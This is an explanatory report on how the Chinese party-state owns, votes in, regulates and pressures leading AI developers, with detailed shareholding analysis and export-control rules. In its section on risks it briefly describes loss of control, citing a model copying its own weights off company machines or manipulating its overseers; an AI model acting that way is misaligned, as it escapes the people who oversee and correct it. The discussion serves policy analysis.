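# State control of advanced AI in China and how it changes the risks

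## What does it mean for a government to control an advanced AI system?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Chinese companies work under a one-party state that regulates them, invests in some of them and expects their help. Some writers fear that a very powerful AI system would do more harm if that state controlled it than if a private firm did. Others reply that a private firm can be just as dangerous when nobody can stop it. Much of the dispute depends on what "control" means.

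A modern AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model gets better at predicting text or finishing tasks. Training a model and running it for millions of users both take a lot of compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, so some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others, including many Chinese developers, publish open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and alter.

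A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a model can stop being one within months. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which AGI matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The political worry is much the same under either definition. Such a system could do the work of a whole ministry of analysts and programmers, and the person directing it would not need those workers' consent.

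In China, "the government" is too narrow a term because the Chinese Communist Party leads the ministries, the courts and the army, and its committees sit alongside state offices at every level. Writers on China call this arrangement the party-state. An instruction from a party secretary can outweigh one from a minister, even if no statute mentions it.

### Four kinds of control

Saying that a government controls a company can mean that the government owns shares, holds votes, can give orders the company must obey, or uses what the company makes. These often go together, but a government can have one without the others.

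A government can own a fifth of an AI company and still be unable to win any vote that the founder opposes. Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou called Heron has built a frontier model. The founder owns 25% of the shares, private investors and staff own 54%, a city government fund owns 20% and a national fund owns 1%, so the state owns 21% in total. If each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one, there are 325 votes for every 100 shares. The founder casts 250 of them, or 77%, and the two state funds together cast 21, or about 6%.

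The national fund's 1% might carry a special right, though, such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. Lawyers call this a golden share, and it could let the national fund block decisions that the city could not block with its 20%.

A government body can give Heron orders without owning any of it. China's internet regulator, for example, can keep Heron's chatbot off the market until the answers satisfy it, and the founder's 77% can't prevent that. A government body can also use the model without owning a stake, holding a vote or giving Heron orders. A police bureau three provinces away may do this by buying access, and it is the part of the state that the people under surveillance will encounter. The city fund may never have run the model.

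If Heron publishes its weights, the police bureau can run the model without being a customer. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. After publication, neither the founder nor the party can recall the copies.

In California too, the government could have some of the four kinds of control without the others. The US government would probably own no part of Heron. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act lets the US executive compel private companies to accept contracts for national defence, though how far that power would extend to frontier AI is disputed.

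Each kind of control also requires different evidence. Company registers and stock-exchange filings show who owns shares and often who votes them. Statutes show part of the state's power to command a developer, but officials can also give orders by telephone, which leaves no public record. Procurement notices and leaks reveal some of the state's use of AI systems, but some use never becomes public. A small state shareholding is therefore weak evidence that the state could not direct a developer, and even a large one is weak evidence that it actually does so.

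### The Chinese developers

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, compared with three American companies competing at the frontier. Ten of the Chinese companies come up most often.

Five are start-ups. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund and became famous for its R1 model. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu AI in Beijing in 2019. The company is now called Z.ai and makes the GLM models. It became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language models and a popular video generator. StepFun, also in Shanghai, specialises in models that handle images and sound as well as text.

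The other five were large businesses before they built language models. Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud provider, makes the Qwen family and previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July 2026. ByteDance, known abroad for TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot and makes Seedance, a video generator whose clips alarmed Hollywood studios earlier in 2026. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models. Baidu, the search company, was one of the first Chinese firms to release a ChatGPT rival, Ernie Bot, in 2023. Huawei makes telecommunications equipment and the Pangu models, but its Ascend chips matter more, as a domestic substitute for the American chips that US export controls keep out.

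None of the ten is a government laboratory. Their ownership is complicated, and specialists disagree over whether China has a state AGI project. Gul thinks American labs make "moonshot attempts" at AGI, while China focuses more on practical uses and spreading them through the economy.

### How far behind they are

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Using a combined index of many tests, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of 14. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. It also found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, had overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. A later Epoch AI comparison found that open-weight models, a class that Chinese developers now lead,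 have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute gives a similar range of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag may reach nine months and connects this to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's outputs.

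Other sources describe American and Chinese models as nearly level. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index showed a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models. In October, the state newspaper's article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Yet that same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, at 46. The best open-weight models from DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 32, below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at 36. On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model had trailed the leader by three points.

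The choice of test probably explains much of this. The new version of the index takes 60% of its weight from tests whose questions or answers are private, so developers cannot train on them, and it drops some older tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how large the effect can be. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and a little below GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A test cannot separate strong models well when they all score above 90%, so a gap of 3% on such a test is compatible with a lag of half a year. CAISI and China Daily each belong to a government with a stake in the answer, but Epoch AI's figures are close to CAISI's.

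Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's list in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press report *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) on ABC News. The lag also varies by skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. On a set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software break-in, while the strongest models did so on about 20.

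However, one of Kimi K3's ten attempts completed the whole network attack, and the testers concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself. A lag in capability matters a good deal to people who fear that one country will gain a decisive military lead, but it matters much less for harms that need only a good enough model, such as a police force reading its own citizens' messages.

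### Where the concern came from

In 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe what followed as a mobilisation of ministries, provinces, research institutes and private firms. Cities competed for companies with subsidies and research parks, and the country's many existing government venture funds turned towards AI. Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as facial recognition, speech recognition and factory automation, and the plan had little to do with AGI. But several of those applications were surveillance tools, which the state deployed widely.

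Singer and Sheehan also find a cycle in the policy since then. China's leaders loosen the rules and push for growth when they feel behind, as they did after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and reassert political control when they feel strong, as in the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022. If this pattern holds, a Chinese breakthrough would tend to lead the party-state to tighten its control over the companies that made it, although Singer and Sheehan think a weak economy now pushes leaders toward looser rules.

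American concern developed separately. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay hostile to US policy, traces it to specialists who wanted to govern AI by restricting compute. In 2021 and 2022 they worried about misuse in general. The focus then narrowed to China as an "authoritarian" state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first, and in October 2022 Washington imposed sweeping controls on chip exports. The essay calls the shift misguided, partly because China's leading developers are civilian companies with "little or no links" to the military. But that claim covers only existing ties, while supporters of the controls worry about what the party-state could order those companies to do.

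Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this fear in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that systems far beyond human ability could soon follow, and that they would give whichever state held them an overwhelming military advantage. He warned that American labs guarded their secrets so poorly that they were in effect handing them to the Chinese Communist Party. He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by the end of the decade. That November, alarm about a state-run project in Beijing led the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, to urge a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse).

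Many Americans assumed that China was well behind in AI until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which performed close to the best American models at lower cost. The news wiped about $1 trillion off US technology shares, by Gul's figure. Chinese leaders seem to have been surprised too. Singer and Sheehan report that the leaders responded with new confidence, inviting top AI developers to high-level party meetings and encouraging local governments to put AI into critical infrastructure.

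### Four risks and two explanations

People worry about several kinds of harm. Surveillance is the use of AI to watch, identify and censor more people than human staff could. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as they intend. It can include surveillance, as well as cyberattacks, military and intelligence operations, and help with biological weapons. Power concentration happens when a person or small group gains power that others can no longer check or take back. At the extreme, it leads to lock-in, a political order so hard to change that it may last indefinitely. Loss of control happens when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot correct or stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a model that copies its own weights off the company's machines or manipulates its overseers.

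State control could raise some of these risks and lower others. In the first three cases, the system does what the people controlling it want, and the danger comes from those people. In the last, the system doesn't do what they want, and a government that could halt every AI project in the country at a day's notice might help. The party-state also has its own list of dangers. ABC News reported that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that "hostile forces" could use AI against the country's political and ideological security, for instance by mass-producing deepfake rumours. Much of what Chen fears is free political speech produced with AI.

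The central claim in the debate is that a very capable AI system is more dangerous under state control than under private control, especially if the state is the Chinese party-state. A state with AGI also has police, prisons and an army, which a company lacks, and China has no independent courts or free press to constrain the government.

The main rival view is that constraints on the controller matter more than whether the controller is public or private. On this view, people are protected when somebody can refuse an order, sue, publish or vote the controller out. A founder with 77% of the votes and no serious regulator may be less constrained than a public agency with strong oversight. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to design a US government project with such oversight. Congress would give an expert board binding power over decisions to train new models, staff would have a protected channel for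 dissent, and the project would prepare in advance for "internal power grabs". She takes no position on whether the project should exist, but her safeguards make sense only if a state project can be run well or badly.

Defenders of the central claim can reasonably reply that the two things are connected, because states make and enforce the rules that bind companies, while no comparable authority can bind a state that its own courts and voters cannot restrain. China alone cannot settle the point, since the controller there is both a state and lightly constrained. Comparisons within China help more. If the party can direct a private developer as easily as a state laboratory, private ownership there protects very little, and the lack of independent courts and a free press matters more than who owns the company. But if private owners can refuse, stall or move abroad, private ownership offers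 some protection even under the party.

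## Who owns China's leading AI companies, and who holds the votes?

Private owners can restrain the party-state only if they hold the votes, as the founders of DeepSeek and MiniMax clearly do. But government money has reached at least four of the five leading start-ups, often through investment funds whose names on a share register don't show their link to the state.

### Tracing a stake back to its owner

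Multiplying the percentages along a chain of ownership gives the look-through stake. If a city owns 40% of an investment fund, and the fund owns 10% of an AI firm, the city's stake in the firm is 40% of 10%, or 4%. If the city also owns half of another fund that has 2% of the firm, that adds 1%, for a total of 5%.

This is a share of the money, not of the votes. The fund is the firm's shareholder, and the fund's manager decides how to vote. Many such funds are limited partnerships, in which the limited partners supply nearly all the capital and a general partner, who may supply almost none, manages the fund. So the city can have a 4% financial interest in the firm but no vote, while a manager with hardly any money in the fund casts 10% of the votes.

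The calculation can also understate control. If the city owned 51% of an ordinary company that owned 10% of the AI firm, the city's look-through stake would be 5.1%, but it could probably direct the whole 10%.

Some indirect stakes are tiny. In July 2026 Korrun, a luggage maker, announced that it indirectly owned 0.0114% of DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026), an article in the Chinese securities newspaper 证券时报. Korrun had invested in a partnership that owned 8.52% of DeepSeek, so it owned about 0.13% of the partnership. Several state-owned banks also have an indirect interest, through the National Green Development Fund. These indirect stakes do not show that Korrun or the banks help decide how DeepSeek trains its models.

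### Five start-ups

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traces shareholdings in DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun as of 6 August. WireScreen sells ownership data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that state money is widespread and hard to find. The table gives WireScreen's figures, which predate DeepSeek's autumn funding round.

| Company | Founders' stake | Government stake | Who holds the votes |
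|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, 81.6% | A national AI fund, 0.28% | Liang, apart from the AI fund's small vote |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% of the Beijing company | 18 government bodies, 18.1% of the Beijing company | Yang has a majority of the Beijing company's shares; the foreign parent's register is not public |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% | Government bodies, 4.9%; Tsinghua University, 3.5% | The eight are the largest known bloc |
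| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, 22.7% | No figure | Yan, with 72.1% of votes when the company listed |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin, 99% on an outdated register | Shanghai state funds and China Life, percentages unknown | Unclear until the new register appears |

Moonshot's Beijing company has 13 direct shareholders, none of which is a government body. WireScreen traced the investors behind each shareholder and found 18 government bodies among the ultimate owners. The national pension fund has 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7%, the central agency that oversees state-owned companies 1.3% and the city government of Yangzhou 1%. The smallest stake, 0.1%, belongs to a district office. Together the 18 own more than a third of the shares that Yang does not own. WireScreen leaves state enterprises (4.5%), government guidance funds (3.6%) and state-linked insurers (1.8%) out of that total.

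The 18.1% is not a single block of votes. The investors put their money in through funds whose managers cast the votes, and their aims differ, since a pension fund is looking for returns while a city is trying to attract employers. The party could in principle instruct all 18 investors, but their fund managers would still have to agree, and Yang would still have his majority.

The figure also covers only the Beijing company. Like many Chinese start-ups, Moonshot has had a parent company registered abroad, in which venture investors hold their shares, partly because Chinese rules limit foreign ownership in some internet businesses. Reports of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36%, and the company has never confirmed one. Moonshot may combine the two layers of ownership before a Hong Kong listing. If it does, the overseas investors would probably become direct shareholders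 in the Chinese company, and the government's percentage would shrink even if it sold no shares.

The register was badly misleading about who owned StepFun. It listed the chief executive as owning 99% of the company even though Tencent was among the backers, presumably because the outside investors held their shares abroad. StepFun dismantled its foreign structure in April 2026. Shanghai state investors had joined its January funding round, so the new register should show a noticeable government stake.

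The Zhipu percentages are more reliable because they come from the company's listing prospectus. Zhipu is also the company where government shareholders could matter most in an ordinary vote. The founders' group has only 30.2%, so the 8.4% held by government bodies and Tsinghua might decide a close contest. MiniMax is at the other extreme and is much like the imaginary Heron. Yan's shares carry extra votes, so he controls the company with less than a quarter of the equity. Alibaba, the largest outside shareholder, has 12.6% and can't outvote him.

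Large private technology companies are the most common outside owners of the start-ups. Tencent has invested in all five and Alibaba in three, and both also build competing models.

### DeepSeek's June round

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026, because Liang could pay for it from his hedge fund. In April there was talk of a modest deal of at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation, and speculation that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state chip-industry fund known as the Big Fund, would lead it. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang instead became the largest investor himself, with around 20 billion yuan of his own money.

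DeepSeek's funding round closed in June at more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. The Information first reported its unusual terms, and The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* summarises them. Commercial investors, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, had to invest through a limited partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes and cannot sell for five years. By contrast, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state-backed fund separate from the Big Fund, bought its shares directly and can vote them.

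The company registry confirmed the outline in July. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, gives the partnership 8.52% of DeepSeek and the AI fund about 0.28%, the same figure as WireScreen's. The fund paid about 0.98 billion yuan, which values DeepSeek at roughly 350 billion. The partnership's investors paid about 30 billion for their 8.52%, at nearly the same valuation, so the state fund apparently paid nothing extra for its vote.

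These figures seem to weaken WireScreen's claim that two of Tencent's founders, Pony Ma and Xu Chenye, have personal exposure to DeepSeek through stakes of 1.7% and 1.0%. Tencent owned just over a third of the partnership in July, or about 2.8% of DeepSeek, which is very close to the two men's combined stakes. The founders may be owners only on paper of the companies that Tencent invested through.

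### What a 0.28% vote is worth

The AI fund cannot outvote Liang on anything. If every share carries one vote, the fund has 0.28% of the votes. Liang had 81.6% in August, and he also votes the partnership's 8.52% as its manager, which gave him at least 90% in total. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority for major decisions such as changing the charter or merging with another firm. Liang can reach that alone, and the fund would need more than a third of the votes to stop him.

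A direct shareholding may still be useful to the state. Chinese company law lets a direct shareholder in a limited company inspect its financial reports and the minutes of its shareholder meetings. Tencent invested through the partnership, so it has no such right at DeepSeek itself, even though its investment is larger. A fund that learns early about a planned sale, merger or foreign listing can alert a ministry that has the legal power to stop it.

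The fund might also have a side agreement that gives it more rights, such as a board seat or a veto. No published account of the deal mentions one, and I would not assume it exists, but DeepSeek's charter and shareholder agreements are private.

### The autumn round

DeepSeek began raising money again within weeks. In July it told some prospective investors that it was suspending the deal, partly because Liang was annoyed that remarks attributed to him had leaked, according to Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. Talks later resumed, and by the end of October DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion.

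State-owned investors supplied 27% of the money this time, compared with 2% in June, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The June figure seems to include only the AI fund and exclude small indirect holdings like those of the state banks.

The registry broadly supports the 27%. The new investors entered through another partnership, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists all 31 with their percentages. State-linked investors hold about 25% of the partnership, or about 4.3% of DeepSeek. They are China Mobile and Citic Securities, with 7.65% of the partnership each, China Telecom, and funds linked to China Life and the investment bank CICC. The government's own stake, counted through these companies, is smaller because several of them also have private shareholders.

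*DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the new partnership's investors again have no voting rights. Liang owns 99% of the firm that manages both partnerships (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*). That firm supplied 0.0001% of the new partnership's capital but votes all of the partnership's shares.

Liang's own stake fell to about 67.42%, as calculated in IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). Diluting WireScreen's figure of 81.6% by the new shares gives almost exactly the same number, which is some evidence that WireScreen's arithmetic is right. But Liang also gained the votes on the other investors' new shares. If each share carries one vote, he now casts about 92% of the votes, slightly more than before.

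The AI fund has probably increased its voting stake as well. It invested another 1 billion yuan but is not among the partnership's 31 investors. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3.471 million yuan, of which the partnership contributed 3.439 million, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). The remainder is about 0.16% of the company, which is what 1 billion yuan would buy at the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. If the fund bought those shares directly, it now holds about 0.39%.

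People close to the deal told 杨's newspaper that investors who asked for better terms were given no room to negotiate, and that at least one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from such a structure. The government presumably would not have let its telephone companies accept these terms if it had been determined to own DeepSeek's votes, so it may have decided that it didn't need them.

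### Golden shares

*Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025) traces the golden share, a small state holding with special rights, to Britain in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government wanted to keep a veto over industries it was privatising. Other governments increasingly use golden shares in foreign takeovers, for example to block a company from selling assets or moving its headquarters, according to Caixin's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026).

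The buyer in China is usually a fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The fund buys about 1% of a subsidiary, and a new director often joins the board at around the same time. Besides a veto, the rights can include a say in what the company publishes, though von Carnap warns that the details are often unclear.

ByteDance is the best-documented case. In April 2021 a company partly owned by the regulator's fund bought 1% of Beijing Douyin Information Service, a ByteDance subsidiary. Wu Shugang, who had long worked for the regulator, became a director with powers that a 1% shareholder would not normally get. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that the charter gave him a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the division of profits, and a vote on the group's top three executives and their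 pay.

The evidence on Alibaba and Tencent is thinner. In January 2023 the regulator's fund acquired 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou to tighten control over content on the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb. The subsidiary then gained a director with the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator, which suggests they are the same person but could be a coincidence. In October 2023 a related company bought into a Tencent subsidiary, Shenzhen Yayue Technology. Sayari, which sells ownership data as WireScreen does, documents the purchase but no particular rights attached to it.

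Golden shares do not all carry the same powers. When Beijing's city broadcaster took 1% of a unit of the video company Kuaishou, the company said the broadcaster had no veto over its business.

All these subsidiaries are in media and internet services, and neither Sayari nor von Carnap shows that the rights extend to the teams that train AI models. Von Carnap's May 2025 list of confirmed cases includes none of the five start-ups. But chatbots would fit the regulator's purpose well, because they produce content for millions of people. The AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is even smaller than a typical golden share, but its size matters less than whether the fund has special rights. A prospectus could show whether it does, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to file one for a Shanghai listing around the end of 2026.

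### State money in venture capital

State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to figures from the data provider Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). As Western venture capital and private Chinese wealth have retreated, national funds, city funds and state-owned companies have taken their place. Much of the state money passes through privately managed funds.

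These are commitments to the whole market, so they do not mean that the state owns 90% of Chinese start-ups. But when most of the money in Chinese funds comes from the state, almost any start-up that raises yuan from them will have government bodies somewhere in its ownership. WireScreen would probably find something similar at a company making batteries or medical devices, so Moonshot's 18.1% is weak evidence of a plan to control Moonshot in particular.

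Officials can still influence a company without holding votes if it depends on state money. A founder has good reason to avoid annoying the government if they need to raise money again next year and nearly all their likely investors answer to some part of it. Liang could put in 20 billion yuan himself and dictate terms to the other investors, but few founders can do that.

### What shareholdings can show about control

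Judging by their companies' share registers, the state very probably couldn't remove Liang or Yan by winning a shareholder vote. The registers also show which parts of the government would profit if a company did well. They can't show that a company is independent, because they don't record requests from regulators or advice from the company's own Communist Party cell.

Founder control may make a company easier for the state to direct. If DeepSeek's votes were spread among dozens of investors, officials who wanted to change its plans through its shareholders would have to persuade or pressure many of them, including some with money and lawyers abroad. Because Liang holds about 92% of the votes, officials need to persuade or pressure only him, and he lives in China. He can outvote the other shareholders, but that protects DeepSeek from the party-state only to the extent that he is free to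 refuse its demands.

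## How does the party-state direct AI companies it does not own?

The Chinese government can put pressure on a founder who refuses an official's request, even if it does not own the company. It can keep the company's chatbot off the market, stop its engineers from leaving the country or cancel the company's sale. Several agencies share these powers. Some of the powers are written into published laws, but the only evidence for others is what unnamed people have told reporters.

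### The duty to help the intelligence services

The National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017, covers private companies as well as state ones. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law", in China Law Translate's English version. They must also keep secret whatever they learn about intelligence work. Article 14 lets the intelligence arms of the state security ministry, the police and the army request this help. The police can impose up to 15 days' detention on a person who obstructs these agencies, and prosecutors can bring charges in serious cases.

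An agency might ask an AI developer for users' conversations, for a copy of unreleased weights, or for engineers to adapt a model. The law mentions none of these, and lawyers disagree about how much it covers. In a 2018 declaration to US regulators on Huawei's behalf, two lawyers from the Beijing firm Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law let the agencies make a company plant spying tools in its equipment. They relied partly on the words "in accordance with law" and on Article 8, which obliges the agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations.

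In a 2019 rebuttal, Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, argued that written legal limits meant little when a company had no practical way to enforce them against the security services. Jeremy Daum, who founded China Law Translate, wrote a February 2024 essay titled *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter*. He thinks critics read too much into Article 7, but that the party-state could press a company without it. On either view, better wording would protect DeepSeek only if a Chinese court were willing to side with the company against the Ministry of State Security.

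There seems to be no public case of an agency using Article 7 on an AI developer, but this is weak reassurance because the article would also require the developer to keep it secret.

### Registration before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, decides when a company may release a chatbot to the Chinese public. This power comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which it issued with six other agencies in July 2023. A developer whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. Much of the assessment concerns political content.

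Baidu demonstrated Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, two weeks after the measures took effect. Five months is a long delay for a frontier model, but the regulator doesn't seem to keep many serious developers out permanently. It had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

The measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable system and use it internally without registering it. Registration lets officials keep a model out of the Chinese consumer market, which matters a great deal to Baidu or ByteDance but much less to a laboratory whose main aim is to build AGI.

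### Party cells

The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and the Company Law obliges companies to provide the conditions for that organisation's activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the managers take them. In a private company, the party organisation has a narrower formal role, which is to promote party policy, see that the company obeys the law and look after relations with the staff.

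ByteDance's experience in April 2018 gives some idea of how the party-state can put pressure on a company it does not own. The broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for sharing jokes. Zhang Yiming, the founder, apologised publicly within a day. He promised to strengthen party-building in the company and to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

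The regulator applied the pressure in that case, and the company strengthened its party organisation afterwards as part of the apology. Party cells may work similarly at AI companies, by passing on what officials want and reporting how staff respond. A senior manager often leads the cell, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell the party's instructions from ordinary management. There is no well-documented case of a cell changing a frontier developer's research plans.

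### Passports and exit bans

In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company, was holding their passports. Two weeks earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. Officials apparently feared that they would reveal secrets, or that the US government would detain one of them as a bargaining chip. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Reports in May 2026 described wider curbs on AI staff.

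Chinese government offices have long collected the passports of officials and managers in state-owned companies. The legal basis for doing this to a private company's engineers is less clear, since the Passport Law forbids withholding a passport unlawfully. The state has a clearer power to stop people at the border. The Exit and Entry Administration Law lets the authorities bar a citizen from leaving if the trip might endanger national security or interests, a standard vague enough to cover almost anyone who knows how a frontier model works.

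These curbs weaken one of the main protections that private ownership could offer, which is that engineers can leave if they object to what a model is for. They can still resign, but they cannot easily take an AI job abroad.

### American money and the Manus order

Officials also influence who may invest. The Information reported, in its article on the DeepSeek passports, that authorities in Zhejiang, the company's home province, were screening potential investors before letting them meet its managers. More recently, officials have reportedly told AI companies to get clearance before accepting American investment.

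Since January 2021, China's state planning agency and commerce ministry have run a security review of foreign investment. Outside the defence sector, the published rules cover only deals that give a foreign investor actual control of a company in an important field. A foreign venture fund buying 3% of a start-up would not normally need approval. If companies need clearance for such a stake, they are following an instruction that goes beyond the published rules. The United States also restricts American investment of this kind, under a Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025.

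The state used the security review to prohibit Meta's acquisition of Manus, even though Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. The company's founders had developed a popular AI agent in China, and at the end of 2025 they agreed to sell the company to Meta, reportedly for more than $2 billion. The commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese law. In March the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the planning agency's review office prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

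Neither Meta nor the company it bought was based in China, but Beijing had leverage because the technology came from China and the founders had gone back there. Beijing can still put pressure on founders who move abroad if they keep family, staff or property in China.

The government has since made the same route harder to use. New rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. They extend China's technology-export rules to transfers made as part of a foreign investment, according to *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* by Zhong Lun, the law firm that had defended Huawei.

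### The October 2026 export controls

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added personalised recommendation technology to the list, which gave it a say over whether any sale could include TikTok's algorithm. The July 2025 revision added battery technologies, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* takes as a sign that China is confident of its lead in that field.

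Officials had also been discussing limits on foreign access to the best frontier AI models since June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks, the planning agency took part, and the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. Reuters reported in July that officials had consulted companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that the talks covered unreleased models. Until October, the only evidence was accounts of private meetings and one unofficial proposal from legal scholars.

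On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries jointly published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the export-control catalogue (商务部, 2026). The government would ban exports of 14 of these technologies and restrict exports of the other 26 (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The announcement cites the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology imports and exports.

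A model's treatment depends on how it leaves the country. The table combines the commerce ministry's published answers to journalists with state media's account of the draft.

| What the company wants to do abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sell access to a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface, or put a small version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
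| Share technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Publish restricted technology as open source, or use it in the company's own overseas data centres | Automatic licence |
| Install a restricted model on other machines abroad | Export licence |
| Export a large model trained on "core data", or an agent built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Banned |

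The most detailed account of which models are restricted comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises its post. A model could be restricted if it used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, had more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable. Models trained on "important data" would face restrictions at any size.

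The top-ten criterion is unusual because a company can meet it, or stop meeting it, without changing its model. Kimi K3 had slipped to ninth on Artificial Analysis's list by mid-September, and the controls might have stopped applying to it if it had fallen two more places. Officials also have some discretion, because the post doesn't specify which ranking to use.

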